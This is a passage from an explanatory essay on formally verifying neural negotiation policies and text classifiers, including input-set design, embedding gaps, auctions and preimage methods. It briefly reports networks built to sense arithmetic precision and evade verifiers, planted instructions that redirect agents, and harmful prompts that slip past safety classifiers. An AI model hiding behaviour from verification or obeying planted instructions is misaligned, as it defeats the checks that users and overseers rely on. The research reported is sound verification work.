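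It makes sense to first try a query that takes less computation. The author can require the numbers for each issue to be at least 0 and to sum to 1, but allow fractions, which represent mixtures of options. If the verifier proves the claim for all the mixtures, it holds for the real options too. The query that requires whole numbers is necessary only if the counterexample is a mixture.

### Repairing the set one counterexample at a time

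Authors often don't think of every condition in advance, so a natural procedure is to run the verifier, inspect the counterexample and, if it is invalid, add a constraint that excludes it and rerun the verifier. This can go wrong even for a policy with three inputs.

Suppose the seller starts with the original policy and the full box, and the verifier returns the input (0, 1, 1). An inspector who doesn't consider the protocol might blame the time, decide that nobody bids in the last moments, and add t ≤ 0.95. The next run returns another falling bid, with an offer of 0.1. The inspector notices that the bid fell and adds b ≥ p. The verifier then proves the claim, because the lowest remaining offer is exactly 0.4. But every real violation occurs at t > 0.95, which the mistaken constraint removed, so the policy still breaks its limit even though the proof is correct for its input set.

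Running the verifier again will not uncover bargaining situations missing from the input domain X, because it only checks inputs inside X. A counterexample can reveal an input that does not belong in X, but each repair makes X smaller and can remove real situations undetected.

The seller can also test the constraints with a short program that generates legal histories at random, encodes each as an input, and checks that it satisfies every constraint. If the times are spread evenly over the negotiation, a hundred histories have a more than 99% chance of including one that violates t ≤ 0.95. The test could still miss a constraint that excludes only a very rare kind of history.

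The procedure may also never end. Excluding a single input does little, because nearby inputs usually break the limit too. The inspector has to generalise to a rule, and linear rules may not fit the valid inputs. Suppose a policy receives a unit price, a quantity and a total, each scaled between 0 and 1. In a valid input the total is the product of the other two, so the valid inputs form a curved surface. A union of ever smaller polytopes can cover that surface more and more tightly, but it always includes some invalid inputs, and the policy may break the limit on one of them after each refinement.

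VNN-LIB 2.0 lets users write the multiplication directly, but a particular verifier may not be able to use it. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools handled most of the queries in the new language but fell back on the old version for anything they did not support.

### How exactly an input must satisfy the constraints

Computers round numbers, so a verifier may return a counterexample that breaks a constraint by a tiny amount. The 2026 competition no longer allows such errors in the input. The organisers compute the output in a fixed software environment, and if it meets its condition only to within 0.0001, the tool still receives full points, but they don't use that result to mark another tool's proof as wrong.

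The seller's policy shows why strictness about inputs matters. If the deadline coefficient were two-thirds, the lowest valid offer would be exactly 0.4, and the claim would be true. But with a tolerance of 0.0001 on b ≥ p, a counterexample could use a bid 0.0001 below p, which would lower the offer to 0.39997. Ladner and colleagues note that under the old rules, one tool could prove a claim and another refute it, and both could count as correct.

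The rule has the odd effect of applying the lenient standard to input requirements that the author builds into the network as conditions on an output. In SAT ReLU, the requirement that inputs be whole numbers is one of these, so an input that is almost but not quite 0 could earn full points.

Requiring exact equality also causes trouble. In double-precision arithmetic, adding the weights 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 from left to right gives exactly 1, but adding them in reverse order gives slightly less. A constraint that the weights sum to exactly one could therefore exclude weights that a real user entered. It is safer to allow sums within a narrow band around one and to state the band explicitly in the query.

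The order of operations can also change what the network does. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour in response. All the verifiers they tested failed to bound these networks' actual outputs, because the verifiers assume exact arithmetic. A seller who wanted to appear firm could, in principle, hide the option of going lower in the same way, and no choice of X would reveal it.

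### Histories that the policy rules out

The policy's behaviour can rule out inputs that the protocol allows. The seller's policy never asks for more than 0.6, so if talks end as soon as a bid reaches the asking price, the previous bid p is always below 0.6. The author could add p < 0.6 as a constraint, but unlike b ≥ p, it depends on the network, and retraining could make it false.

Constraints of this kind are much harder to write for a policy with memory. A recurrent network keeps a *hidden state*, a list of numbers that it updates at every turn and uses in place of the full history. The hidden state affects the next offer, so the verified set has to cover it. Only some hidden states can arise in real negotiations, and a person is unlikely to be able to describe them by hand.

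*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) shows how to compute the situations and hidden states an agent can reach. The method starts with all possible opening situations and works out what can follow, one step at a time. The environment may respond in several ways at each step, much as a buyer may make any legal bid. Someone specifying a negotiation could then state the protocol as a rule about the next move, instead of listing constraints on the whole history. The rule and the network must both be piecewise linear, as they are in the seller's example.

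Proofs show that an algorithm can always settle a claim about a fixed number of steps, but that no algorithm can settle every claim about an endless process. Claims about talks with a deadline of 20 rounds are therefore decidable in principle, although the number of variables grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

Boxes can also be too loose to prove a true claim. Hosseini and colleagues describe a small recurrent network that keeps a running total, which cannot go below zero. At each step it adds one hidden value and subtracts another that is always at least as large, so the total stays at zero. Both values depend on the same inputs, but a box treats them as independent and allows the added value to be at its highest while the subtracted value is at its lowest. The upper bound on the total then rises to 1, 2 and 3 over three steps. The box method therefore returns "unknown" for the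 claim that the total is at most 2 after the third step, while an exact mixed-integer encoding proves it.

For talks without a deadline, an *inductive invariant* can sometimes prove that the policy always keeps to its limit. This is a set that contains every opening situation and that no possible step can leave, so it is enough to show that the policy keeps to its limit everywhere in the set. The earlier argument about Sengupta and colleagues' network, that offers above the threshold lead only to more such offers, has this form. Hosseini and colleagues search for invariants by expanding from the opening situations or shrinking from all conceivable ones, and return "unknown" if neither succeeds within a chosen number of steps.

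All of this assumes that the verified policy makes every offer. If a person takes over for one round, or the owner replaces the network during the talks, the policy may face a history that the proof does not cover.

### Why auctions are easier

In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits a bid without seeing the others. If each bid can be any number from 0 to 1, every combination of bids is valid, so the box contains exactly the valid inputs without further constraints. Two studies of neural auctions show how much this helps, but they also show that computing power can still limit what a verifier covers.

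Both concern *strategy-proofness*, which means that no bidder can gain by misreporting what the goods are worth to them. In *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) examined networks that take bids for several items and decide who gets each one and what everyone pays. They chose a set of true values for the bidders, encoded the network as an integer program, and searched every false bid one bidder could make. This gives a firm upper limit on what that bidder could gain by lying. With two bidders and two items, the limit averaged between 0.011 and 0.017, on a scale where a bidder could get at most 2. The usual method, which improves a false bid step by step, found on average only about 60% to 80% of the possible gain.

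Curry and colleagues searched the false bids completely, but for only 1,000 randomly drawn sets of true values. They used 3,000 for the step-by-step method, a method that cannot prove anything. With two bidders and two items, the network has four inputs, and each search varied two and fixed the other two. A thousand such slices have no volume in a four-dimensional box, so the results prove nothing about the values between them. Searches took longer for larger auctions, averaging 161 seconds with two bidders and three items.

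*Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (Guo, Liu and Conitzer, 2026) proves strategy-proofness over the whole box for single-item auctions in which one bidder's value may give information about another's. Such an auction is strategy-proof if a winner who raises their bid while the other bids stay the same still wins (*monotonicity*), and if the winner pays the lowest bid that would have won. The network only has to satisfy monotonicity, because the payments then follow from the allocation.

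The monotonicity check puts two copies of the network into one mixed-integer program. The bids are the same in both, except that one bidder's bid is at least as high in the second copy. The program searches for the largest increase in that bid that changes the winner from this bidder to a particular rival. If no such increase exists for any bidder and any rival, the network is monotone for every possible combination of bids. "No sale" counts as a rival, so n bidders require n² programs, or 25 for five bidders.

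The networks had to be very small, with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each. Guo and colleagues tested them on 65 distributions of values with two to five bidders. On all but two of these, which they designed to be difficult, at least six in ten training runs produced a network that passed without further correction. The small size reduced revenue only slightly. With five bidders, the auctions earned on average 0.87% less than a theoretical maximum that no auction can reach.

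When a network failed, the researchers could add the counterexamples to its training data and penalise the violation. Every point in the box is a legal set of bids, so every counterexample was valid and showed a fault in the network rather than in the input set.

Bargaining lacks this convenience because the protocol limits which bids can follow earlier ones, the policy's own offers become part of its later inputs, and the terms of a deal often include categories and whole numbers. An auction designer can avoid all three complications by asking each bidder for one number at the same time.

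A negotiator's designer can sometimes recover part of the advantage by changing what the box describes. For the seller, the verifier could choose any two numbers x and y between 0 and 1, and a sorting step before the policy could pass on the smaller as the previous bid and the larger as the latest. The box would then produce every legal pair of bids and no illegal ones. Sorting two numbers takes one ReLU, since the larger is y + max(0, x − y) and the smaller is x − max(0, x − y). A simple method for sorting ten bids takes 45 ReLUs. The verifier has to analyse these extra neurons, and the sorting removes only falling bids. It would still allow an input with two different bids before any time has passed.

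## When the input is the text of a negotiation

An agent that negotiates by reading messages has no input coordinate for the latest bid or the time elapsed. Its input is still numeric, so a verifier can analyse it, but nobody can tell by looking at the numbers whether they encode a real message. Researchers have worked on this problem since at least 2019, using networks that classify messages instead of making offers.

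### From sentences to vectors

Software first splits a message into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network then looks up each token's *embedding*, which is a list of numbers, or vector. Some systems also use a separate network, an encoder, to turn a whole sentence into one vector. Training tends to give nearby vectors to words or sentences with similar meanings.

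A length limit makes the number of possible messages finite, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens still allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens, too many for any program to run the network on each one. A verifier can instead bound the network's output over a continuous region of vectors, so one calculation covers every point in the region. For text, whoever writes the query draws this region around the vectors of one or more sentences.

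*Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) argues that boxes around word vectors still make sense for text because similar words lie close together. A box around "cheap" might indeed contain "inexpensive", but almost every other point in the box corresponds to no word, because the vocabulary is a set of separate points.

### The embedding gap

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, use the term *embedding gap* for two problems. One is that an encoder gives every sentence a vector, but most vectors match no sentence. A box drawn around sentence vectors therefore consists almost entirely of excess inputs.

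Sentences with different meanings can also have nearby vectors, so a region drawn for one meaning may include another. Casadio and colleagues asked a chatbot, Vicuna, to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One result, "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", no longer asks whether the listener is human. If both versions lie in a region where a verifier has proved that a classifier always detects that question, the proof guarantees that the classifier gets the new version wrong.

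Bargaining has worse cases, such as "I can't go below 50" and "I can go below 50", which differ by two characters and have opposite meanings. An encoder may well place them close together. Casadio and colleagues compared original and edited sentences by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With the smallest encoder, 99.24% of the word-level edits to questions about robots scored above 0.6. Adding or removing "not" was one of six kinds of edit. If all six were equally common, at least 95% of those edits scored above 0.6.

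Sharing a region does no harm if the claim being verified sets the same seller's limit in every situation, because the verifier then checks the same threshold for both sentences. But if the seller types one of them as an instruction to her agent, "can't" sets a limit of 50 and "can" removes it, while the query has only one output condition for the whole region. Requiring at least 50 throughout would be safe, but the verifier might then report a violation when the agent had correctly followed the looser instruction. Dropping the requirement would leave the limit unchecked.

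*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) measures the danger for a particular sentence by comparing two distances. The first is the distance from the sentence to the farthest edit that keeps its meaning, such as a synonym or a harmless typing error. The second is the distance to the nearest edit that changes its meaning, such as a negation, a new quantity or a swap of roles. If the second distance is larger, a ball around the sentence can contain every harmless edit and no edit that changes the meaning. Someone has to list both sets of edits in advance, and the result applies only to the listed edits.

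### Boxes around single sentences

Casadio and colleagues tested how well boxes represent sentences in two tasks where a mistake could do harm. In the first, a classifier has to detect questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, which some laws would require a chatbot to answer truthfully. The R-U-A-Robot dataset for this task contains 6,800 messages. The researchers counted 2,720 clear cases and 680 ambiguous ones as positive, for a total of 3,400 positive examples. In the second task, the classifier has to detect medical questions so that a chatbot can avoid giving advice. The medical dataset contains 2,917 questions, 1,417 of them medical.

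An existing encoder supplied the sentence vectors, and the classifier received 30 numbers per message. It had one hidden layer of 128 neurons and correctly classified about 94% of the test messages in each task. The verifier analysed only this small network and took the encoder's output as given. For each box, it had to prove that the classifier labels every vector inside as positive.

The paper measures *verifiability*, the share of boxes for which the verifier succeeds, and *generalisability*, the share of a new set of paraphrases whose vectors fall inside the boxes. Only generalisability gives a rough idea of how many real messages the verified set includes. The paraphrases came from automatic edits, such as misspelling a word, dropping one or changing the word order.

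The smallest boxes were cubes that extended 0.005 in each direction from a positive sentence. The largest was a single box around all the positive sentences, which the researchers then shrank by moving one side at a time until no negative sentence from the dataset remained inside. They also rotated the axes so that the boxes fitted the sentences more tightly. These are the results for the robot questions with ERAN, an incomplete verifier:

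| Input set | Boxes | Verified | Paraphrases inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes of radius 0.005 | 3,400 | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Cubes of radius 0.05 | 3,400 | 0.00% | 38.47% |
| One shrunken box | 1 | 0.00% | 50.91% |
| Boxes around word-level edits | 3,400 | 1.80% | 47.67% |

The small cubes held 2,821 of 144,500 paraphrases, an average of less than one per cube. The contrast was even sharper on the medical questions, where ERAN verified 97.86% of the small cubes, but they held only 10 of 11,209 paraphrases. A seller who published only the verifiability of such cubes could advertise thousands of proofs that covered hardly any of the messages a buyer might send.

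The shrunken box held about half of the paraphrases, but ERAN never verified it. Since ERAN is incomplete, this doesn't show that the classifier made a mistake inside the box. But the box has more than 10⁴⁹ times the volume of a small cube, so it includes an enormous range of vectors that weren't in the classifier's training data.

### Boxes around paraphrases

To build the boxes in the last row of the table, the researchers started with a sentence such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" They made six edited versions by dropping a word, repeating one, adding a negation, changing a verb between singular and plural, changing its tense, and reordering words. They embedded all seven sentences and set the box's limits for each coordinate to the lowest and highest values among the seven embeddings.

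These boxes had about the same average volume as the cubes of radius 0.05, but they held more paraphrases and were easier to verify. Marabou, a complete verifier, proved the claim for 11.69% of the boxes and 1.79% of the cubes, so the direction in which a box extends matters as well as its size. Together, the boxes held nearly half of the paraphrases but filled only about 6 parts in 10²³ of the box that encloses all the training sentences, so sentences evidently occupy a tiny part of the space.

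Casadio and colleagues raised the verified share of the word-edit boxes from 11.69% to 45.12% by repeatedly searching each box for a vector that the classifier handled badly and training the classifier on it. Adding the edited sentences to the training data left the share at about 11%. This makes sense because the verifier has to cover the vectors between the sentences, and extra sentences do little to train the classifier there. On the medical questions, the search-based training raised the verified share of boxes around rewritten sentences from 61.57% to 82.24%, and the competition winner α,β-CROWN verified 88.41%.

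The generalisability figures are probably too high, for two reasons. The test paraphrases came from the same kinds of automatic edit as the boxes, and people may phrase a question in ways that no such edit produces. The figures also count paraphrases in every box, whether or not the verifier succeeded there.

In later experiments in the same paper, the researchers counted only the verified boxes, added rewordings by Vicuna, and discarded any paraphrase whose cosine similarity to the original was 0.6 or less. In the best result for the robot questions, 21.89% of boxes were verified and these held 21.65% of the paraphrases, so almost four-fifths of the paraphrases had no proof. In the best result for the medical questions, 73.47% of boxes were verified and these held 70.6% of the paraphrases. The robot dataset is probably the better guide to a counterpart who can choose her own words, because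 it deliberately includes many different ways of asking one question.

### Paraphrases that change the meaning

All these boxes depend on the edits preserving meaning. Two people checked this by comparing 290 pairs of original and edited sentences. For Vicuna's rewordings of the robot questions, one judged that the label was still correct in 78% of cases and the other in 70%, and they often disagreed about which ones. Some medical rewordings were absurdly literal, such as "I seem to have misplaced my period" for "Where did my period go??"

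Whether an edit is harmless also depends on the task. "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" still asks about the speaker's identity, so Casadio and colleagues could treat negation as harmless for the robot questions. They excluded it for the medical questions, where it would turn "pain when straightening knee" into "no pain when straightening knee". In bargaining, negation can reverse an offer, and a typing error can change the price. Their character-deletion rule keeps the first and last characters of a word, but if it treated numbers as words, it could still turn 150 into 10.

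The paper measures the resulting damage as *embedding error*, the share of boxes that contain at least one sentence of the wrong class. The highest embedding error was 3 out of 3,400 boxes, or 0.09%, and the medical boxes had none. If the verifier had passed all three boxes, they would make up about 0.4% of the boxes it passed. One sentence of the wrong class, "You a chump" (edited from "Are you a chump?"), fell inside a box meant for questions about robots.

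Casadio and colleagues conclude that the problem is real but does not seem severe. That is fair for their tasks, but the measure can detect errors only on sentences that someone has tried. It also gives each edited sentence the label of its original, so if an edit turned "I can't go below 50" into "I can go below 50", the measure would record no error. A bargaining version would need people to label the edited messages, especially those in which a number or a negation has changed.

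### Larger models

The robot and medical classifiers now form a benchmark called safeNLP in the annual verification competition. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues describe 1,080 boxes in the 30-dimensional space, with 20 seconds allowed for each. Each classifier has only about 4,200 parameters. Casadio and colleagues put the limit for the best verifier at tens of millions of parameters, while BERT, an early language model that is small by current standards, has about 110 million.

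One way around the size limit is to verify only the end of a large network. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, did this for three classifiers that screen messages for harmful content, the largest based on the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 10,000 harmful prompts through each model and drew boxes around the vectors that reached its last layer. That layer converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a score between 0 and 1, so the lowest score in a box is easy to calculate exactly.

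Every box contained a vector that the classifier would wrongly pass as harmless. Nobody can convert these vectors back into text, so they might have been spurious violations. But Kezins and colleagues also checked the prompts they had used to build the boxes, and some of these scored between 0.002 and 0.070, well below the lowest cut-off of 0.13, so the classifiers did fail on real messages. A seller who finds an unreadable counterexample in bargaining could likewise run the real messages behind the box through the network. A single offer below the limit would show that the network fails on real messages. If they all pass, the counterexample could still be either real or spurious.

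The boxes for the largest model also left out most of what they were meant to include. A single box around its harmful prompts held only 23% of the harmful prompts the researchers had set aside for testing. The proof also starts at the last layer, so it doesn't cover how the rest of the model turns a message into a vector.

*Veriphi* (2026) mentions a different approach called BEAVER, which explores the texts that a language model could generate instead of a region of embeddings.

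### Writing the query in ordinary language

Another recent project, *Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026), tries to make queries easier to write by translating a user's plain-English requirement into a standard query. A language model first identifies the objects the requirement mentions and what may happen to them. For "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded", it should return the beak and the action of covering it. An object detector then finds the beak in a photograph, and the user approves or rejects the result. Finally, a program writes limits for the pixels in that area and passes them to an ordinary verifier.

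The language models identified the objects and actions correctly in 85% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the task. The best single setting for finding the objects in photographs succeeded only 55% of the time, although at least one setting was right in 83% of cases. For a table of credit applications, the program only had to match names such as "age" to columns, and it was always right.

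The seller's three-input policy resembles the credit table. A language model could plausibly turn "the buyer never lowers a bid" into b ≥ p, because both quantities have their own coordinates, but the seller would still have to mention the rule. In one of the paper's examples, the applicants are "younger than 50", but the printed constraint also allows an age of exactly 50. A similar slip in a price limit could decide whether the claim is true.

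The method is less useful when the policy reads text. Elboher and colleagues tested it on tables and images and designed a version for sound, but they didn't apply it to networks that read text. Each query also concerns changes to one particular input, not every input of a given kind. And no coordinate of a sentence vector stands for "the buyer has made a genuine offer", so the program would have nothing to match the phrase to. A user can approve a rectangle drawn around a beak, but she couldn't interpret 30 pairs of upper and lower limits on coordinates. The translation makes the claim easier to express, but it doesn't establish which vectors represent which bargaining situations.

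### Whether nonsense counts

A counterexample that looks like nonsense may still be a possible input, because anyone can type and send a meaningless string. Almost every vector in a box matches no sentence, but a vector is impossible as an input only if no string produces it.

A counterpart who can only send text can't send an impossible vector, so a violation that depends on one is spurious. When a policy receives one vector per token, a program can recognise impossible inputs by comparing each vector with the vocabulary. The query can also exclude them by requiring exactly one token in each position, the same whole-number condition that ruled out a mixture of fast and slow delivery. A sentence encoder makes the check much harder, because it requires searching for a string that produces the vector, and an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that none exists. The author could avoid the search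 by including the encoder in the verified network, but the network might then be too large for the verifier.

Meaningless strings need different treatment. The robot dataset labels the message "are robot you you a" negative because it isn't grammatical. But an automatic edit of "are you a robot" could produce a very similar string, which the method would count as positive. There may be no correct label, since the label depends on what the message means and this one has no clear meaning.

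A fixed price limit avoids that difficulty. Suppose a buyer sends "fifty below you you go" and an agent with a limit of 40 replies with an offer of 30. Nobody has to interpret the message to see that the offer is too low. If the commitment has to hold against hostile messages, this offer violates it. The buyer also has a reason to look for such strings, because she gains from the lower price. This is an argument from incentives, not an experimental result. The planted instructions in Liu's benchmark show that wording alone can change what an agent does, but those messages were meaningful.

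One can object that a commitment concerns only genuine offers. A person who heard a string of random words would ask what they meant, and few people would feel bound by a price they had named in reply. Including every possible string also makes the claim much harder to prove, so a seller whose agent is reliable in all sensible conversations might end up with no proof at all. A claim limited to sensible conversations may be enough for a seller who deals with cooperative partners and can cancel an obvious mistake.

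But someone then has to decide which messages are genuine. A buyer who writes "cant go abov 50" has misspelled two words, but his meaning is clear. If the seller decides after the event, she can protect her limit by cancelling the offer of 30, but she can also back out of any other offer she regrets by calling the buyer's message unclear. Schelling's house buyer has no such excuse, because he loses his bet if he goes above his limit, whatever the seller said to persuade him. A price limit meant to work the same way should cover every message the agent will accept.

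The set of all strings up to the maximum length is easy to define. An author could enclose it in a box by taking the lowest and highest value of each coordinate across the whole vocabulary and using those limits for every token position. A proof over this box would cover every string of that length, but it would also have to cover a vast number of vectors that match no string. Verification failed on the much smaller shrunken box, which suggests that it is unlikely to succeed here with current methods. Restricting the set to genuine messages might make a true claim easier to find, but nobody can define that restriction exactly.

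The seller can avoid the choice by controlling what reaches the policy. If buyers have to fill in a form with a price and a delivery date, and ordinary software rejects anything else, gibberish can't reach the policy and the constraints for numbers and categories apply again. Casadio and colleagues suggest placing a small verified classifier in front of a language model to catch sensitive messages. A similar filter could screen out gibberish while still allowing free text, but it would also be a neural network, with proofs only for its own boxes, and a buyer could look for a meaningless string that gets past it. A form doesn't have this weakness, but it can't accept "I might manage 0.5 if you can deliver by Friday" unless it has a field for conditions.

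## Input sets built from past examples

When nobody can write down exactly which inputs are valid, authors usually use small regions around recorded cases instead. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2023) calls this "data as specification".

### Neighbourhoods of logged negotiations

Suppose the seller's log contains the input (0.3, 0.3, 0.9), in which a buyer repeats a bid of 0.3 after 90% of the time has passed. The policy's output is an offer of 0.44. In a box that extends 0.02 in each direction from this input, the lowest offer is 0.412, so the verifier proves that the offer stays above the threshold of 0.4. In a box that extends 0.05, the lowest offer is 0.37, below the threshold, partly because the box includes larger drops in the bid, which are illegal.

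The boxes therefore have to stay small. A thousand boxes of the provable size would fill at most 13% of the legal inputs, even if none overlapped, and less than 0.0002% for a policy that received ten bids and the time. The boxes around single sentences likewise covered few paraphrases.

The author could instead use the range of the whole log. If every logged negotiation ended by t = 0.9, the verified set would contain all legal pairs of bids at any time up to 0.9. The lowest offer there is 0.44, so the verifier proves the claim with some margin, but the policy still breaks its limit once t passes 0.95.

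More logs of the same kind would not expose the fault. Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) point out in *VeriFlow* that claims about regions near the data have the same weakness as statistical testing, because both rely on a high-quality data set. The seller could test the policy on every logged input and verify it over the log's full range, and both checks would still miss the last minutes.

### Patterns of active neurons

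Geng and colleagues showed how far real inputs can lie from recorded ones. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and measured the distance between two images by the largest difference at any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. One test image of the digit 1 was 0.53 from the nearest training image, but altering that training image by only 0.2 made the network answer 8. Any provable neighbourhood of the training image has to stop short of the altered copy, so it can't reach the test image. Neighbourhoods of the training images covered 0% of the test images.

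Their alternative groups inputs by which neurons they activate. A ReLU neuron is active if its output is positive and inactive otherwise. The method runs every training image of a digit through the network and counts how often each neuron is active. With a cut-off of 99%, it keeps the neurons that are in the same state for at least 99% of the images. These neurons and their usual states form a pattern, and all other neurons may take either state. The verified set contains every input that produces the pattern, however far it lies from the training images.

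For the digit 1, Marabou proved that the network never misclassifies an input with this pattern. The pattern covered 959 of the 1,135 test images of 1s, or 84%. A looser pattern, which kept only the neurons that behaved identically for all training images, covered 99%. But even when Geng and colleagues restricted this looser pattern to a neighbourhood of radius 0.2 around one image, the verifier found inputs that the network misclassified as each of four other digits. It ruled out misclassification as two more digits and ran out of time on the remaining three.

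A follow-up, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), reduced this trade-off by removing neurons from the pattern one at a time and keeping each removal only if the verifier could still prove the claim. For the digit 0, this shortened the pattern from 751 neurons to 480 and raised its coverage of test images from 72% to 99%. This took 751 calls to the verifier, but a version that removed neurons in random groups needed only 33 and still covered 93%.

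Their aircraft example is closer to bargaining, because its inputs are a few measurements instead of pixels. They tried to cover the region where a collision-avoidance network should advise a weak left turn. Neighbourhoods of three reference points covered 4% of it, and the pattern the three points shared covered 11%. Even a pattern learned from the whole region and then shortened covered only 32%.

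The seller's policy has two hidden neurons, so its patterns are easy to work out. The first neuron is active only when the bid falls. If every logged negotiation followed the protocol, that neuron was never active, and the pattern requires it to stay inactive. This requirement is equivalent to b ≥ p, so the method recovers that condition from the logs without anyone having to write it down.

The second neuron is active after t = 0.7. If 10% of the logged inputs came later than that, the pattern doesn't constrain the neuron. The verified set then runs to t = 1, beyond anything in the log, and the verifier finds the real violation. But if only 1% of the inputs came later, a 99% cut-off requires the second neuron to be inactive too. The set then stops at t = 0.7, and the proof is trivial because the policy's demand is 0.6 throughout the set.

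In the second case, the neuron that causes the violation also excludes that input from the verified set. The method's main drawback is that the input domain depends partly on the network under test. Unusual behaviour is likely to come from neurons that are seldom active, so a pattern based on common activity may well exclude the inputs where the network is most likely to fail. Retraining also changes the set, and two sellers who each advertise a proof covering 98% of past cases could have proved quite different claims.

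Geng and colleagues chose this dependence deliberately, arguing that specifying by hand which images show a 1 is no easier than programming a solution to the original problem. This argument is good for handwritten digits but weaker for numeric bargaining features, because the rules of the talks already supply much of the definition and a buyer presumably wants a claim about the talks rather than the neurons in the seller's network.

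### Global specifications with auxiliary networks

In *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, Boetius and Leue (2023) propose claims about every input in the application's domain instead of using recorded cases.

They build two auxiliary networks by hand instead of training them. The first maps the points of a box to the inputs that the claim concerns. The second takes those inputs and the tested network's outputs, and returns a number that is at least zero exactly when the claim holds. They join both to the network under test, and the verifier then only has to show that the combined network never returns a negative number over the box. The sorting step that turned any two numbers into a legal pair of bids is a small example of the first kind of network.

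This arrangement can also express claims that compare several outputs. To check that a higher bid never lowers the asking price, the first network would produce two inputs that differ only in the latest bid, and the second would subtract one price from the other. The output condition may depend on the input, so the author could also state a price limit that changes when a client tightens her instructions.

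The method doesn't determine which inputs are real. Boetius and Leue take the underlying box from the application, and for images they suggest the space of all pixel values, which is mostly noise, but they include a version of robustness that lets a classifier answer "not robust here" for such inputs. The auxiliary network reproduces constraints the author knows exactly, so it suits the numeric policy better than the policy that reads messages.

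### Computing where the claim holds

Preimage methods compute the part of the input space where the claim holds, instead of checking whether it holds throughout a chosen set. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts with a box and the kind of linear lower bound that ordinary verifiers use. Wherever that bound meets the threshold, the network's output must meet it too, which gives a first polytope of safe inputs. Splitting the box tightens the bounds and adds further polytopes. Stopping early gives a smaller region, but the claim still holds everywhere in it.

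For the seller, splitting once on each of the two neurons gives the exact answer. Among legal inputs, the policy keeps to its limit whenever t ≤ 0.95. This is far more useful than "violated" because it locates the fault, and more useful than the proof up to t = 0.9 because it shows how far the safe region extends. The seller still has to judge whether that region is large enough. A real policy's safe region could consist of hundreds of polytopes in dozens of dimensions, which nobody could judge by reading.

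On networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, PREMAP covered about 91% of the region with an average of 15 polytopes in 11 seconds, while an exact method needed 131 polytopes and almost two hours. Two papers from 2025 extended the approach. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues improved the choice of splits in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025). For a simulated lunar lander, their method reached its target of 75% coverage in 30 seconds, while the original had covered 49% when it timed out after ten minutes. They also tested traffic-sign classifiers, letting a small patch of the image take any colours. The share of cases in which the method covered 90% of the safe region within ten minutes rose from 50% to 85% for one type of network and from 36% to 70% for another.

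The other method is faster but gives up certainty. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2026, first released in November 2025), Marzari, Bicego and colleagues train decision trees on random inputs to propose boxes where the claim seems to hold. They then test each box on fresh random points and keep it only if every point passes. On their hardest control task, 136 boxes covered 90% of the region in 66 seconds, while PREMAP covered 79% with 1,002 polytopes in 656 seconds. The claim failed in about 0.3% of the volume inside the boxes.

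The test uses 1,379 points per box, which is ln(0.001)/ln(0.995) rounded up. If they all pass, the claim holds on at least 99.5% of the box with 99.9% confidence. Suppose a box spans the whole negotiation and the policy breaks its limit only in the last 0.05% of the time. All 1,379 points would miss the violation about half the time, and the method would accept the box. That risk may be acceptable in exchange for speed when the inputs come from the weather, but a buyer can deliberately wait until the last 0.05% of the negotiation, when the policy breaks its limit.

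All these methods start from an outer box that a person has chosen, and they measure coverage by volume. Björklund and colleagues also let the user weight inputs, for example by how likely they are. The original policy stays within its limit on 95% of the legal inputs by volume. Weighting inputs by their likelihood, as estimated from a log that ends at t = 0.9, would raise that figure to 100%.

### When the buyer chooses the input

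Suppose violations make up a share q of past cases. A buyer who bargains as past buyers did has a probability q of meeting one in each negotiation. A q of 1% may seem acceptable, although over 100 separate negotiations she would have a 63% chance of meeting at least one. But a buyer who can find a violation and steer the talks towards it will almost surely meet one, even if q is one in a million.

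The buyer needs no skill to steer the seller's policy. She only has to repeat her bid until the deadline, and she can start at any earlier point in the talks, as long as the seller keeps negotiating.

Research on *strategic classification* studies the same problem for decisions such as loans and college admissions. *Strategic Classification* (2015) models it as a game in which a "Jury" publishes a classifier and a "Contestant", who knows the classifier, then alters her features at a cost. In the seller's case, the cost is delay. Waiting from the middle of the talks until the deadline lowers the price from 0.6 to 0.36, so any buyer for whom the delay costs less than 0.24 benefits by waiting.

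Later work replaces the cost with a graph. Each node is a possible input, and an arrow from one node to another means that a person who starts at the first can move to the second. In *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026), an agent moves to a reachable input that the classifier accepts whenever one exists. The number of such inputs and how often past applicants used them make no difference. Applied to a price limit, this means that an agent needs only one reachable input that violates the limit, so the share of the volume or of the log that such inputs make up is a poor measure of the risk.

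The seller could try to keep the policy secret. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) examined agents who can't see the current classifier and respond to a weighted average of past ones. In the worst case, hiding the classifier led to many times more mistakes than revealing it. The result concerns classifiers that change from round to round, so it doesn't show that secrecy always backfires. But secrecy is even less useful for a policy that never changes, because its past offers show how it will behave next time.

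Secrecy also conflicts with the purpose of the proof. A buyer who checks the proof needs the network, and she can then run the same verifier on inputs outside the verified set. If the seller's proof covers t only up to 0.9, a query for t between 0.9 and 1 would return the violation almost at once. Most buyers won't do this by hand, but a software agent that negotiates for many of them could do it once and reuse the answer.

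### When the announcement changes the log

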